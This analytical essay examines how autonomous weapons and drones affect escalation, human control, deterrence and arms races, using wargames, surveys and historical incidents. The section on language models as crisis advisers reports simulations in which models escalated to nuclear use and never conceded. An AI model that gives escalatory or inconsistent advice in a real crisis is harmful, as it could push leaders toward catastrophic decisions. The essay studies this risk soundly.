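In June 2025, drones launched near an unprepared enemy did far more damage than drones that gave several hours' warning. Israel began its war with Iran that month using air strikes and drones. Israeli officials said that agents had smuggled the drones into Iran and used them against air defences and missile launchers. Iran replied with about 1,000 drones, which had to fly more than 1,000 km, and Israel's military said that it stopped over 99% of them. Ukraine's raid on Russian bomber bases earlier that month also relied on drones hidden close to their targets. Both surprise attacks took months of secret preparation, so a government could not easily improvise one during a crisis. Neither attack disarmed its victim, since Iran and Russia both continued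 to launch missiles and drones.

American plans for Taiwan depend on the first weeks of a war. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commanded US forces in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invaded. Thousands of uncrewed aircraft, boats and submersibles would hold up the invasion for about a month while other forces arrived. An invasion fleet is a good target for such weapons because it is large and slow, has to cross at least 130 km of open water and cannot hide. If the plan worked, China would have less reason to attack.

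Whether arming Taiwan with autonomous weapons would make a crisis safer depends on where the weapons are. If Taiwan already has them in hundreds of hidden sites, a Chinese first strike would destroy only a small share, and Taiwan could wait until the invasion fleet sailed before using the rest. If most of them are in a few warehouses, China could gain a lot by bombing those first. If they are still in the United States or Japan when the crisis begins, China has a reason to invade before they arrive. The weapons' range is also a problem, because a drone that can cross the strait can attack ships while they are loading in Chinese ports. Taiwan's commanders would be tempted to attack then, before the fleet spread out, and China's commanders would know this.

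## What human control does in a crisis

A commander who wants to attack first can still decide to wait. If the weapons fire by themselves, there may be no time for that decision, so many proposals require a person in the loop. That person might have to do any of four jobs, and could be good at one and useless at another. An operator can catch a false alarm. An officer can interpret the other side's actions. A leader can hold back for political reasons even when an attack is real. Somebody also has to be able to stop the weapons once both sides agree to a ceasefire.

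The first two jobs help prevent two kinds of escalation that Horowitz and colleagues distinguish. Accidental escalation begins with something nobody meant to do, such as a malfunction, and catching false alarms prevents it. Inadvertent escalation begins with a deliberate step that the other side takes as far more hostile than it is, and reading the other side's intentions helps a government avoid such steps.

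### Catching false alarms

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning computer indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He doubted that the Americans would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. He reported a malfunction, and he was right. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, but he judged the warning partly by how a nuclear war would probably begin, which the computer did not take into account.

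Such a person can greatly reduce the risk of a mistaken attack. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Arland's software wrongly signals an attack once in every 10,000 encounters and that its boats meet Borea's 1,500 times a year. The chance of at least one false signal in a year is 1 − 0.9999^1,500, or about 14%. If an officer catches 95% of false signals, only one encounter in 200,000 leads to a mistaken attack, and the chance of at least one such attack in a year is below 1%.

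| Share of false signals the officer catches | Chance of a mistaken attack in one year | Chance in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the boats fire by themselves | 14% | 53% |
| 50% | 7% | 31% |
| 95% | 0.7% | 4% |

The calculation treats encounters as independent, but false signals may come in clusters, because the same low sun can cause them on all twenty boats. A crisis would also bring more encounters a day and make officers more nervous.

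A false signal does the most harm when the other side's software responds to it. Stock markets have already had this problem. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. Automated trading contributed to the fall. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) say in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that it wiped out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes. An automatic rule at a Chicago exchange paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and when trading resumed, prices steadied and began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices, and regulators introduced automatic pauses, known as circuit breakers, for individual shares.

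CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the fear of a "flash war", a similar chain reaction between weapons. Unlike traders on an exchange, two navies have no outside authority that can pause them both. If Arland's boats stop shooting for five seconds and Borea's do not, Arland may lose its patrol, and nobody can undo the loss. The nearest thing to a circuit breaker is an officer on one side who refuses to shoot back. If Borea requires human approval for return fire, it might lose a few boats to Arland's mistake without the incident turning into a battle.

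Better engineering can make false signals rarer, but Leys argues that it cannot make these encounters fully predictable. A navy whose boats always behaved the same way would be easy to beat, so each side has a reason to make its boats hard to predict.

### A third of a second per target

People can catch false alarms only if they have time to look. Suppose 100 missiles approach Arland's fleet at 300 metres a second, and the fleet's radar first detects them 10 km away. They will arrive in about 33 seconds. If one operator has to approve every shot, the operator has a third of a second for each missile. People need most of that time just to press a button when a light comes on, so the operator would have almost no time to judge whether each missile is real.

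More operators would help, but not enough. Giving each missile ten seconds of attention would take 34 people, all ready when the attack began. One person's time would be better spent on a single question about the whole group, such as whether this is an attack at all. Thirty-three seconds might be enough for that, and it is closer to what Petrov did. The operator would then be supervising the system (on the loop) instead of deciding about each missile (in the loop).

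The danger of a mistake also depends on what the machine is approved to do. If Arland's guns shoot at missiles that don't exist, they waste ammunition, but if its boats shoot at Borea's boats, they may start a war. A navy could therefore let software intercept incoming missiles while keeping a person in charge of return fire, although this gives up some of the protection of an instant counter-attack. Even a purely defensive weapon can kill people if it mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

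### When people trust the machine too much or too little

That happened twice during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both its crew, after the Patriot's software mistook the jet for a missile. Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy jet and killed the pilot. Horowitz gives both incidents as examples of automation bias. Soldiers were supervising the batteries, but according to *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), established practice favoured the automated settings.

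*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that automation bias can erode people's ability to control a system they are supposedly supervising. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the main danger of military AI lies in how people use and over-rely on it, rather than in the technology itself. That claim is too strong for two swarms that clash before anyone can react, but it fits the Patriot cases well.

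People can also distrust a machine that is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. An autonomous weapon with the same information might not have fired.

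Horowitz and Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify ten aircraft, each partly hidden, as friendly or hostile. People had seven or ten seconds for each one. In most rounds, an AI program or a human analyst then offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and people could change their answer.

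Participants changed their answer after receiving advice 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, a statistical model estimated that people who knew least about AI would change their answer 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Willingness to defer seems to rise with a little knowledge of AI and fall with a lot. Changing an answer is sensible if the advice is right, so these figures measure how much the advice influenced people, not how often they made mistakes.

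Kahn and her co-authors repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared their errors with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials with correct advice, and only about half the advice was wrong. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and allowing for other differences between the groups, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

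The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. This would be a serious problem if it meant that soldiers ignore accurate warnings, but the figure is harder to trust. The analysis covers 516 trials by cadets, which is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice (236 cadets did five each, with advice in 44% of them, or about 519). So it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, and cadets who kept their answer in those rounds were not rejecting its advice.

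The result on wrong advice is encouraging because it suggests that trained people with several seconds to look can catch most errors, though perhaps not 95% of them. But the cadets were volunteers taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, and they were not under fire. They also had more AI education than the public sample, most of whom took the test three years earlier. The experiment also could not test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm and people stop watching for themselves.

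### Reading intentions and holding back

An officer can make a correct identification and still not know what the other side wants. In 2020 RAND, an American research organisation, published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a report built around a wargame in which people played China against the United States and its allies. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems. According to Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation, which describes the game move by move, China left many battlefield decisions to AI, while the United States and Japan kept people in charge and relied more on uncrewed forces.

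Early in the game, the AI sent one Chinese destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed. China then used submarines and drones to keep civilian ships in port, sinking an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. China may have thought these attacks carried little risk because they killed nobody. The United States and Japan decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed submarine. China answered with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

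RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. It expected the situation to be most dangerous when machines make the decisions and people are in the line of fire. However, keeping people in charge had the disadvantage of letting China decide when to escalate.

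Players also used their weapons' autonomy settings to show resolve. During an exercise near disputed islands, the American and Japanese players set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous, and China only watched. In a real crisis, a rival might not know about such a change, or might take it as preparation for an attack. All this evidence comes from a single game, which can show how a misunderstanding could happen but not how often. Other players might have recognised the one-ship blockade as a warning, and human commanders give puzzling orders too.

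Leaders can also understand what has happened and still choose not to respond. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet forces in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane and killed its pilot. President Kennedy's advisers had already agreed that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible if this happened. Kennedy held back, and the two governments reached a settlement the next day. A machine following the agreed plan would have bombed the site. But human control did not prevent the shootdown itself, because Soviet officers in Cuba fired without Moscow's approval. Restraint like Kennedy's requires a decision by someone who can weigh the whole crisis, not just a soldier at each launcher.

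Autonomy might occasionally make restraint easier. In one of Leys's scenarios, a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet, Russia blames a malfunction, and Turkey asks its NATO allies to retaliate. The United States doesn't know whether Russia is telling the truth, but it can use the possible malfunction as a reason not to fight. Leys admits that leaders may hold the weapon's owner responsible anyway. If a state blamed software every time, others would also soon stop believing it.

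### Language models as crisis advisers

Leaders might now get some of their advice from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. These models could influence the person who is supposed to exercise restraint, even though they are not weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

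The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 64% to 86% of their games. None chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 reached tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its games without a deadline, but in all of its games with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases came from simulated accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's action with a more violent one. Only the player whose action was replaced knew it was an accident. Both accidents led to all-out war partly because GPT-5.2 had already chosen extreme actions.

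The models look less warlike in other tests. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend what a state should do in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the state and the wording and asked every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons between 8% and 23% of the time, depending on the model, and most of these answers recommended only a threat.

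Inconsistency was the bigger problem. All five answers to an escalation question agreed only 43% of the time, so a leader who asked twice might easily get different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That could be sound advice, since states differ, or a bias they learned in training.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the design of the game explains much of the escalation. In their own wargame, models playing two nuclear-armed states found ways out of a border crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson gave one side the explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three versions of one game, each run only a few times. Their game also let players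 write their own moves, whereas Payne's had them choose from a list, and League and Dawson accept that they cannot tell which difference mattered.

None of these three studies compares the models with people in the same crisis, so they don't show whether leaders would do better alone. An earlier US–China game that Jensen and colleagues cite did make that comparison and found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts. Models released since these tests may behave differently. For now, the results are a good reason not to treat a model's advice as an independent check on a hasty commander, because its answer may depend on how the commander describes the goal and the deadline.

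### Giving up control on purpose

A state might deliberately remove people from the loop to make a threat more believable. Suppose Borea would gain the equivalent of 10 boats by seizing an Arland island but lose 50 if Arland retaliated (these numbers are also invented). The threat works only if Borea thinks the chance of retaliation is above 20%. If Borea expects Arland's cabinet to back down and puts the chance at 10%, it will take the island. If Arland announces that autonomous weapons will retaliate without asking the cabinet, and Borea raises its estimate to 90%, the island is probably safe.

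Leys imagines the United States programming weapons near the Korean border to attack North Korean targets if enough troops crossed. The weapons would also cut all contact with American commanders at that moment, so that nobody could call off the attack. South Korea might find this promise of help more convincing than an ordinary one. But a software fault or a large military exercise could start a war that neither side wanted.

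Some evidence suggests that such threats would work. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed over 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that a computer would launch the weapons automatically. This made the public about 13 percentage points more likely to believe the threat. Members of parliament became 9 points more willing to back down, although on average they did not find the threat more believable. Perhaps they were less sure what a computer would do and did not want to take the risk.

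The effect is modest, and the survey told people that the automatic system existed. A real government would have to prove that it had one, which is difficult because it could be bluffing and would not want to show its software to a rival. Even if the rival believed the government, the threat would become harder to withdraw.

Arland's threat deters Borea only if Borea also believes that staying away from the island will keep it safe. The same problem arises when two sides try to end a war. In the scenario in which American submersibles sink a Chinese cruiser during a ceasefire, the United States wants to stop but cannot communicate with its weapons until it restores its satellite links, so China cannot rely on an American promise to stop.

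For example, suppose a real ceasefire is worth 20 to Borea, but Borea loses 40 if it lowers its guard and Arland's weapons keep attacking. If fighting on is worth zero, Borea should accept a ceasefire only if it thinks the chance of further attacks is below one third. So Arland may be unable to get a ceasefire because of weapons it no longer wants to use. CNAS similarly warns that fighting at machine speed could make wars harder to end.

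Some soldiers have also fought on because they did not know a war was over. Leys mentions the Japanese holdouts who stayed in the jungle for years after 1945. They hardly affected the peace because a man with a rifle on a remote island could do little damage. A submersible that kept fighting after a war could do much more, because it can sink a warship.

Engineers could reduce the problem by making a weapon shut itself down unless it receives a new order within a set time. With a limit of seven days, the submersibles in Leys's scenario would have stopped attacking before the ceasefire, which came after two weeks. An enemy could exploit the limit by jamming the signal for a week, and Borea might not believe that the limit existed. Still, a navy can choose a limit that suits the mission and keep some control over when its weapons stop without constant radio contact.

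### American, Chinese and Russian rules

US policy allows all these choices. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. The exemptions include supervised weapons that defend ships or bases against attacks too fast for people to handle. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

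The directive also requires an autonomous weapon to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. Leys's submersibles might still meet this requirement if their commander had ordered an open-ended patrol.

The Pentagon still preferred the directive's term, "autonomous weapon systems", in October 2026, according to Horowitz and Kahn's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Because the directive is an internal policy, the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress. Congress may add its own rules, and the Senate's draft of the annual defence bill contains dozens of pages of detailed regulation on autonomous weapons and military AI.

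Horowitz and Kahn think the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was partly about definitions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to "fully autonomous weapons", whereas the Pentagon's category also includes weapons that a person supervises and can stop. The scope of a ban could vary widely depending on which definition applied. The two sides also disagreed about who should set the limits. A company can refuse to supply its model for a certain use, but this does little to control weapons that run on other software. Horowitz and Kahn add that it is not yet clear what a large language model would contribute to such a weapon, since weapons need well-tested software with a narrow task.

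China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. One criterion is that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started, so an autonomous boat with an off switch would fall outside the definition even if it fired too quickly for anyone to use the switch. Russia accepts that people should remain in control but says each state should decide how, and it has opposed a new treaty. Neither country has published an approval procedure as detailed as the American one, so outsiders know less about their military orders than about their diplomatic positions.

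The United States, China and Russia are closer on nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues count all three among seven nuclear-armed states that have said, in some form, that people will stay in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. For other weapons, what a military builds is better evidence of human control than what its government says. If Ukrainian investigators are right that the Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia had no antennas for contact with an operator, nobody could have called them back after launch.

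## Whether losing machines instead of people calms or provokes

Russia risked no crews when it sent its drones to Zaporizhzhia. A government will send a machine on a mission it considers too dangerous for people, so there are more confrontations. If the other side destroys the machine, nobody dies, so there is less pressure to retaliate. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2025), in *The Remote Revolution*, argues that drones therefore make conflict more frequent but less likely to escalate. Whether war becomes more likely overall depends on which effect is larger.

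### More incidents, less danger in each

The expected number of fights is the number of incidents times the chance that each one starts a fight. In an invented example, Arland and Borea have 40 incidents in ten years when crews sail their patrol boats, and each incident has a 5% chance of starting a fight. Without crews, the chance falls to 1%, but the number of incidents rises.

| Patrols | Incidents in ten years | Chance that each starts a fight | Expected fights in ten years |
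|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Uncrewed, with three times as many incidents | 120 | 1% | 1.2 |
| Uncrewed, with ten times as many incidents | 400 | 1% | 4 |

Removing the crews makes each incident one-fifth as likely to lead to a fight, so it reduces the total number of fights as long as incidents rise less than fivefold. Arland does not control the number of incidents alone, because Borea may sink more boats if it expects no retaliation for sinking empty ones. Fights also differ in size, and four that destroy only boats may be better than two that kill sailors, provided none of the four grows into a war.

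### Seven teams and a lost aircraft

Lin-Greenberg tested the calming effect with wargames in autumn 2017, described in *Game of Drones* (2019). He randomly assigned 28 people with military experience to seven teams playing American planners. In the scenario, an imaginary country had shot down a US reconnaissance aircraft over the territory of a US ally, and each team had 30 minutes to plan a response. Three teams read that the aircraft's four crew members had died. The other four read an otherwise identical scenario in which the aircraft was a Predator drone.

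*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports that all three teams that lost a crew planned military strikes, and that two of them also sent troops across the border to recover the bodies. None of the four teams that lost a drone planned a strike, and one of them agreed, "We are not going to war over a Predator." These four teams preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, fighter escorts for later flights and a show of force.

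If losing a crew had made no difference and three of the seven teams were going to strike anyway, the chance that those were exactly the three that lost a crew would be 1 in 35. So the result is probably not luck. But nobody played the enemy, so the games ended at the point where a real crisis might have become dangerous.

### Both effects in the same survey

In his doctoral dissertation, *Remote Controlled Restraint*, Lin-Greenberg (2019) also measured the tendency to take more risks. He gave 78 American officers three hypothetical situations and randomly varied whether the aircraft had a crew.

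| What the officers would do | Nobody aboard | Crew aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Launch an air attack on a chemical weapons plant | 63% | 31% |
| Go as far as shooting down a foreign attack aircraft that approaches a base | 51% | 10% |
| Respond with a show of force or an air strike after losing a reconnaissance aircraft | 37% | 81% if the pilot died |

Only 8% would have sent ground troops to attack the plant. After the loss of a reconnaissance aircraft, 53% wanted a military response even if US forces had rescued the pilot. Lin-Greenberg takes this as a sign that officers see crewed aircraft as fundamentally different, whether or not anyone dies. But the groups were tiny, and the gap between 53% and 37% is only three officers. The 2022 article reports the same pattern among 158 officers, which makes the finding more credible.

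The three rows can also be read as one sequence, in which a state sends an aircraft, its rival shoots it down and the state responds with force. Multiplying the percentages gives this sequence a probability of about 12% with a drone and 2.5% with a crewed aircraft. Officers were less than half as likely to want a military response after losing a drone, but on these figures that restraint was more than offset because they were twice as likely to send one and five times as likely to shoot one down. If only air strikes count as a military response, the sequence is still almost four times as likely with a drone.

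Lin-Greenberg does not multiply his results in this way, and the calculation is only suggestive. It combines three unrelated scenarios, and American officers answered for both sides. A strike to avenge a dead pilot may also be more likely to lead to war than a strike over a drone. Even so, the calm reactions in the wargames do not show that drones make crises safer overall, because every team began with an aircraft that had already been sent out and shot down.

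### Incidents since 2015

The closest real comparison is between two Russian aircraft that Turkey shot down about a month apart. The first, in October 2015, was a drone that had entered Turkish airspace, and Russia took no visible action. The second, in November, was a jet, and a pilot died. Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels in Syria and a Turkish supply convoy, and imposed sanctions on Turkey.

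Leys compares two incidents at sea in 2016. Americans were outraged when Iran detained ten US sailors in January, but hardly reacted in December when China seized an American underwater drone, which it soon returned. In March 2023 a Russian fighter hit the propeller of an American Reaper drone over the Black Sea, and the operators had to bring it down in the water. The United States protested and kept flying drones in the region. A collision near China in 2001 was much harder to settle because it killed a Chinese pilot and left 24 Americans in Chinese custody for 11 days.

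The United States and Iran came much closer to war in June 2019, when Iran shot down an American Global Hawk drone that cost about $130 million. President Trump prepared air strikes but called them off because he thought the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of a machine. The United States carried out a cyberattack instead. "We had nobody in the drone," Trump said, adding that a crew would have made a big difference. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) concludes that the empty aircraft prevented a wider war. That is probably right, but Trump nearly launched the strikes, so losing a machine does not guarantee restraint.

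In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Poland asked its allies for consultations and NATO strengthened its eastern defences, but neither side attacked the other. Later that month, three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace, and NATO pilots intercepted them without shooting. MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* also contrasts these two responses, both of which fit the officers' answers about intruders. The incursions have continued. In September 2026 NATO jets shot down a drone over Lithuania that had probably come from Belarus and was likely carrying explosives (Dapkus 2026, *NATO jets down drone over Lithuania*). Each incident has ended without escalation, which may be one reason why there are so many.

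The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is harder to interpret. India opened with air and missile strikes after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and both countries then used large numbers of drones. The drones let each government respond without risking pilots, but they did not keep the fighting small. Within days, shortly before a ceasefire, both sides were attacking air bases. In the 2019 crisis, India reportedly threatened missile strikes after Pakistan captured an Indian pilot, and Pakistan released him before any took place. The two crises suggest that a captured pilot can make a crisis worse but is not necessary for escalation.

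Governments may also send drones mainly where they expect little trouble, which would make drones look more calming than they are. Lin-Greenberg replies that countries use them in important disputes too, such as the one in the South China Sea. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it.

### When the lost machine is an autonomous weapon

Most of the drones in these incidents were remotely piloted or flew a preprogrammed route, but the calming effect comes from having nobody aboard, so it should also apply when a state loses an autonomous weapon. After the accidental fight in the strait, neither Arland nor Borea would have dead sailors to avenge, and both could treat the wrecked boats as a costly mistake.

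But Lin-Greenberg's teams had lost one unarmed aircraft, which a participant called mostly disposable. Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken when repeated losses hamper a state's military operations, especially if it has few drones. Arland might accept the loss of one boat, but it could not accept losing all twenty if they were all that kept Borea out of the strait. In RAND's wargame, Chinese attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft led the other side to sink a crewed submarine.

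Autonomous weapons may also operate close to people. In one of Leys's scenarios, an American fighter pilot and four autonomous escorts fly through disputed airspace over the South China Sea. A Chinese drone comes so close that one escort's software classifies it as a danger to the pilot, and the escort rams it. Each government accuses the other of recklessness and sends more uncrewed patrols, but neither has lost a pilot. Leys concludes that autonomous weapons may make crises over disputed territory "more likely but less dangerous". In this scenario, the lower danger depends partly on luck, because debris from the collision could have brought down the fighter.

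People may also be less willing to give a machine the benefit of the doubt. In another of Lin-Greenberg's wargames, a foreign attack aircraft flew towards an air base without answering its radio. Teams that faced a crewed aircraft wondered whether the pilot was lost, was defecting or had a broken radio. In the survey version, 59% of officers who faced a drone cited hostile intent or the need for defence to explain their choice, compared with 36% of those who faced a crewed aircraft.

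With an autonomous weapon, a malfunction is one more innocent explanation. It gives leaders an excuse to stop, but this only helps if they want to stop. In Leys's scenario about the Turkish jet, the United States could call for international inspection of the Russian battery, or for Russia to move its air defences away from the border, instead of retaliating. In another scenario, the same uncertainty makes matters worse. An autonomous American aircraft attacks a Chinese air-defence system after classifying its radar as hostile. Both machines are destroyed along with their records, so nobody can find out why they acted as they did, and each government accuses the other of starting the war.

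### Robots as a tripwire

An alliance may depend on putting people in danger. The United States keeps troops in South Korea partly as a tripwire. They are too few to stop an invasion, but their deaths would make it very hard for an American president to stay out of the war. Schelling said of such troops that "bluntly, they can die". Leys imagines Congress replacing the troops near the border with autonomous sentries that fight just as well. South Korea would welcome the machines but object to losing the soldiers, because a president could ignore the destruction of some robots.

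Suppose Borea would gain 10 by invading Arland if Arland's ally stayed out, and lose 30 if the ally fought (again, the numbers are invented). Invading looks worthwhile if Borea thinks the chance of the ally fighting is below 25%. If the ally had soldiers in Arland, Borea might put that chance at 60%. If it had robots there instead, Borea might put it at 15%, and deterrence would fail. The robots could make up for this by fighting better than the soldiers would. If they cut Borea's gain from 10 to 4, the threshold would fall to about 12%, which is below Borea's estimate of 15%, so Borea would not invade.

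Leys thinks that autonomous weapons stationed alongside American soldiers might make the American promise to defend South Korea slightly more believable. He worries more that American voters who overestimate the weapons may demand that the soldiers leave. South Korea might then build up its own forces, possibly including nuclear weapons.

The argument assumes that soldiers' deaths would force a president to fight. When North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane in 1969 and killed 31 people, the United States sent a large force to the region but did not attack. A president would find it harder to ignore the deaths of soldiers defending an ally against invasion than the loss of a plane at sea. Still, the case suggests that tripwire forces trigger war less automatically than their name implies, so replacing the troops with robots might weaken deterrence less than Leys fears.

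### Cheap wars against weaker states

When two states are equally strong, an attacker that risks no crews still has to fear retaliation. A dominant power that attacks a weak state has much less to fear, and its own casualties may be the main thing holding it back. Leys describes a dictatorship that is killing protesters and has air defences that can shoot down crewed fighters. If autonomous aircraft could avoid those defences, an American president could threaten air strikes without risking pilots. The threat might save refugees, and carrying it out might make other American threats more believable. But the same aircraft would also make it easier to start a war for worse reasons.

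Simmons-Elder and colleagues expect a government to meet less opposition at home when machines do the fighting, and Lin-Greenberg's surveys of the American public partly support this. Among 1,609 adults, 77% approved of a drone attack on a chemical weapons plant when it was likely to succeed, compared with 53% for an attack by ground troops. When success was unlikely, only 40% approved of the drone attack, so a high risk of failure lowered approval more than the danger to soldiers did. In a smaller survey, 303 people said whether the United States should launch the attack, and their answers showed no clear difference between drones, bombers and troops.

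Winning the first battle is also only part of such a war. Leys notes that nobody seriously expects autonomous weapons to police a country or defeat an insurgency after an intervention. A president who attacks because it seems to put few soldiers at risk may later have to choose between sending soldiers and leaving the country in chaos.

Lucas Schleusener wants Congress to restore some of the political pressure against using force. He proposes that certain powers to use partly autonomous lethal weapons expire unless Congress renews them every two years, and that a named person be responsible for each lethal action. Such rules could make a democracy slower to use force, but they would not restrain a ruler who controls the legislature.

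The weaker state can resist by shooting at the machines. Because this kills nobody, it is less likely to bring heavy retaliation than shooting at a crewed aircraft, as Iran found when it shot down an American drone in 2019. But losing machines may not be painful enough to make a dominant power stop, and the weaker side may decide that it has to kill people somewhere else, perhaps also with drones. In January 2024 an Iran-backed militia's drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria.

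## Arms racing between two powers

A militia can occasionally carry out a deadly raid against a dominant power, but it cannot match that power's arsenal. A state of similar strength can match it, and its rival may then build still more. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described this cycle in two equations. Later researchers have mostly either used or disputed them, and a recent Dutch simulation of an autonomous weapons race builds on them.

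### Richardson's equations

Let *x* be the number of armed boats that Arland owns and *y* the number that Borea owns. Richardson assumed that Arland builds faster when Borea has more boats, and more slowly when its own fleet is already a heavy burden. A lasting grievance against Borea adds a constant amount, whatever the size of the fleets. Borea behaves in the same way, so

yearly change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

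yearly change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to its rival, *a* and *b* measure how strongly its own burden restrains it, and *g* and *h* are the states' grievances, which are negative for a contented state.

Suppose both fleets have stopped changing, and Arland then buys one extra boat. Borea builds until its growing burden balances its reaction, which happens after *l*/*b* extra boats. Arland reacts to those by adding (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*) boats of its own. Each full round therefore multiplies the disturbance by *kl*/*ab*. If that number is below 1, every round is smaller than the last and the build-up dies out. If it is above 1, the build-up never stops. The race is stable only if

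*ab* > *kl*,

so the product of the two restraint terms must exceed the product of the two reaction terms.

Calculus gives the same condition. Let *X* and *Y* be the distances of the two fleets from the point of balance. The grievance terms cancel, so *X* changes at the rate *kY* − *aX*, and *Y* changes at the rate *lX* − *bY*. If both distances grow or shrink in proportion to e^(*rt*), where *t* is time, then (*r* + *a*)(*r* + *b*) = *kl*, or *r*² + (*a* + *b*)*r* + (*ab* − *kl*) = 0. This equation always has two real solutions, which add up to −(*a* + *b*) and multiply to *ab* − *kl*. Every disturbance fades only if both solutions are negative, which requires *ab* to be larger than *kl*.

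The table shows an invented example with two identical states. Each starts with 20 boats and has a grievance that adds 4 boats a year.

| Restraint (*a* and *b*) | Reaction (*k* and *l*) | *ab* | *kl* | What happens to each fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 | Stays at 20 boats |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.04 | Grows to 40 boats and stops |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | Reaches 123 boats after ten years and keeps growing |

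Autonomous weapons could affect both terms. Cheap boats that need few sailors are less of a burden, which lowers *a* and *b*. Boats also cause more alarm when a rival can build them quickly and might use them without warning, and that raises *k* and *l*. But the second row shows that fleets can double without setting off a continuing cycle.

Grievances affect the size of the fleets but not whether the race is stable. In the third row, suppose both states are contented and each grievance is −1. The point of balance is then 10 boats each. If each state starts with 5 boats, both disarm, but if each starts with 20, both build faster every year. So two governments with no quarrel can still race because they began with too many weapons. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemned as aggression was "really only defensiveness".

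Richardson also tried a version in which each state reacts to the gap between the two fleets instead of the size of the rival's. The race is then always stable, because the boats a state adds to catch up also reduce its reason to build more. Richardson rejected this version because arms races do occur. It may still describe navies that only want as many boats as their rival, since they can stop building once they have them. A navy that fears what the rival's boats could do may want many more.

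### How well the equations fit

*Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* explains how Richardson tested his equations on European defence budgets from the years before the First World War. He treated France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Together the four countries spent £199 million in 1909 and £289 million in 1913. Their yearly increase rose from about £6 million to £50 million, and was always close to 0.73 times the amount by which their total spending exceeded £195 million. For simplicity, Richardson assumed that both alliances had the same reaction and restraint terms. On that assumption, reaction exceeded restraint by 0.73, so the race was unstable.

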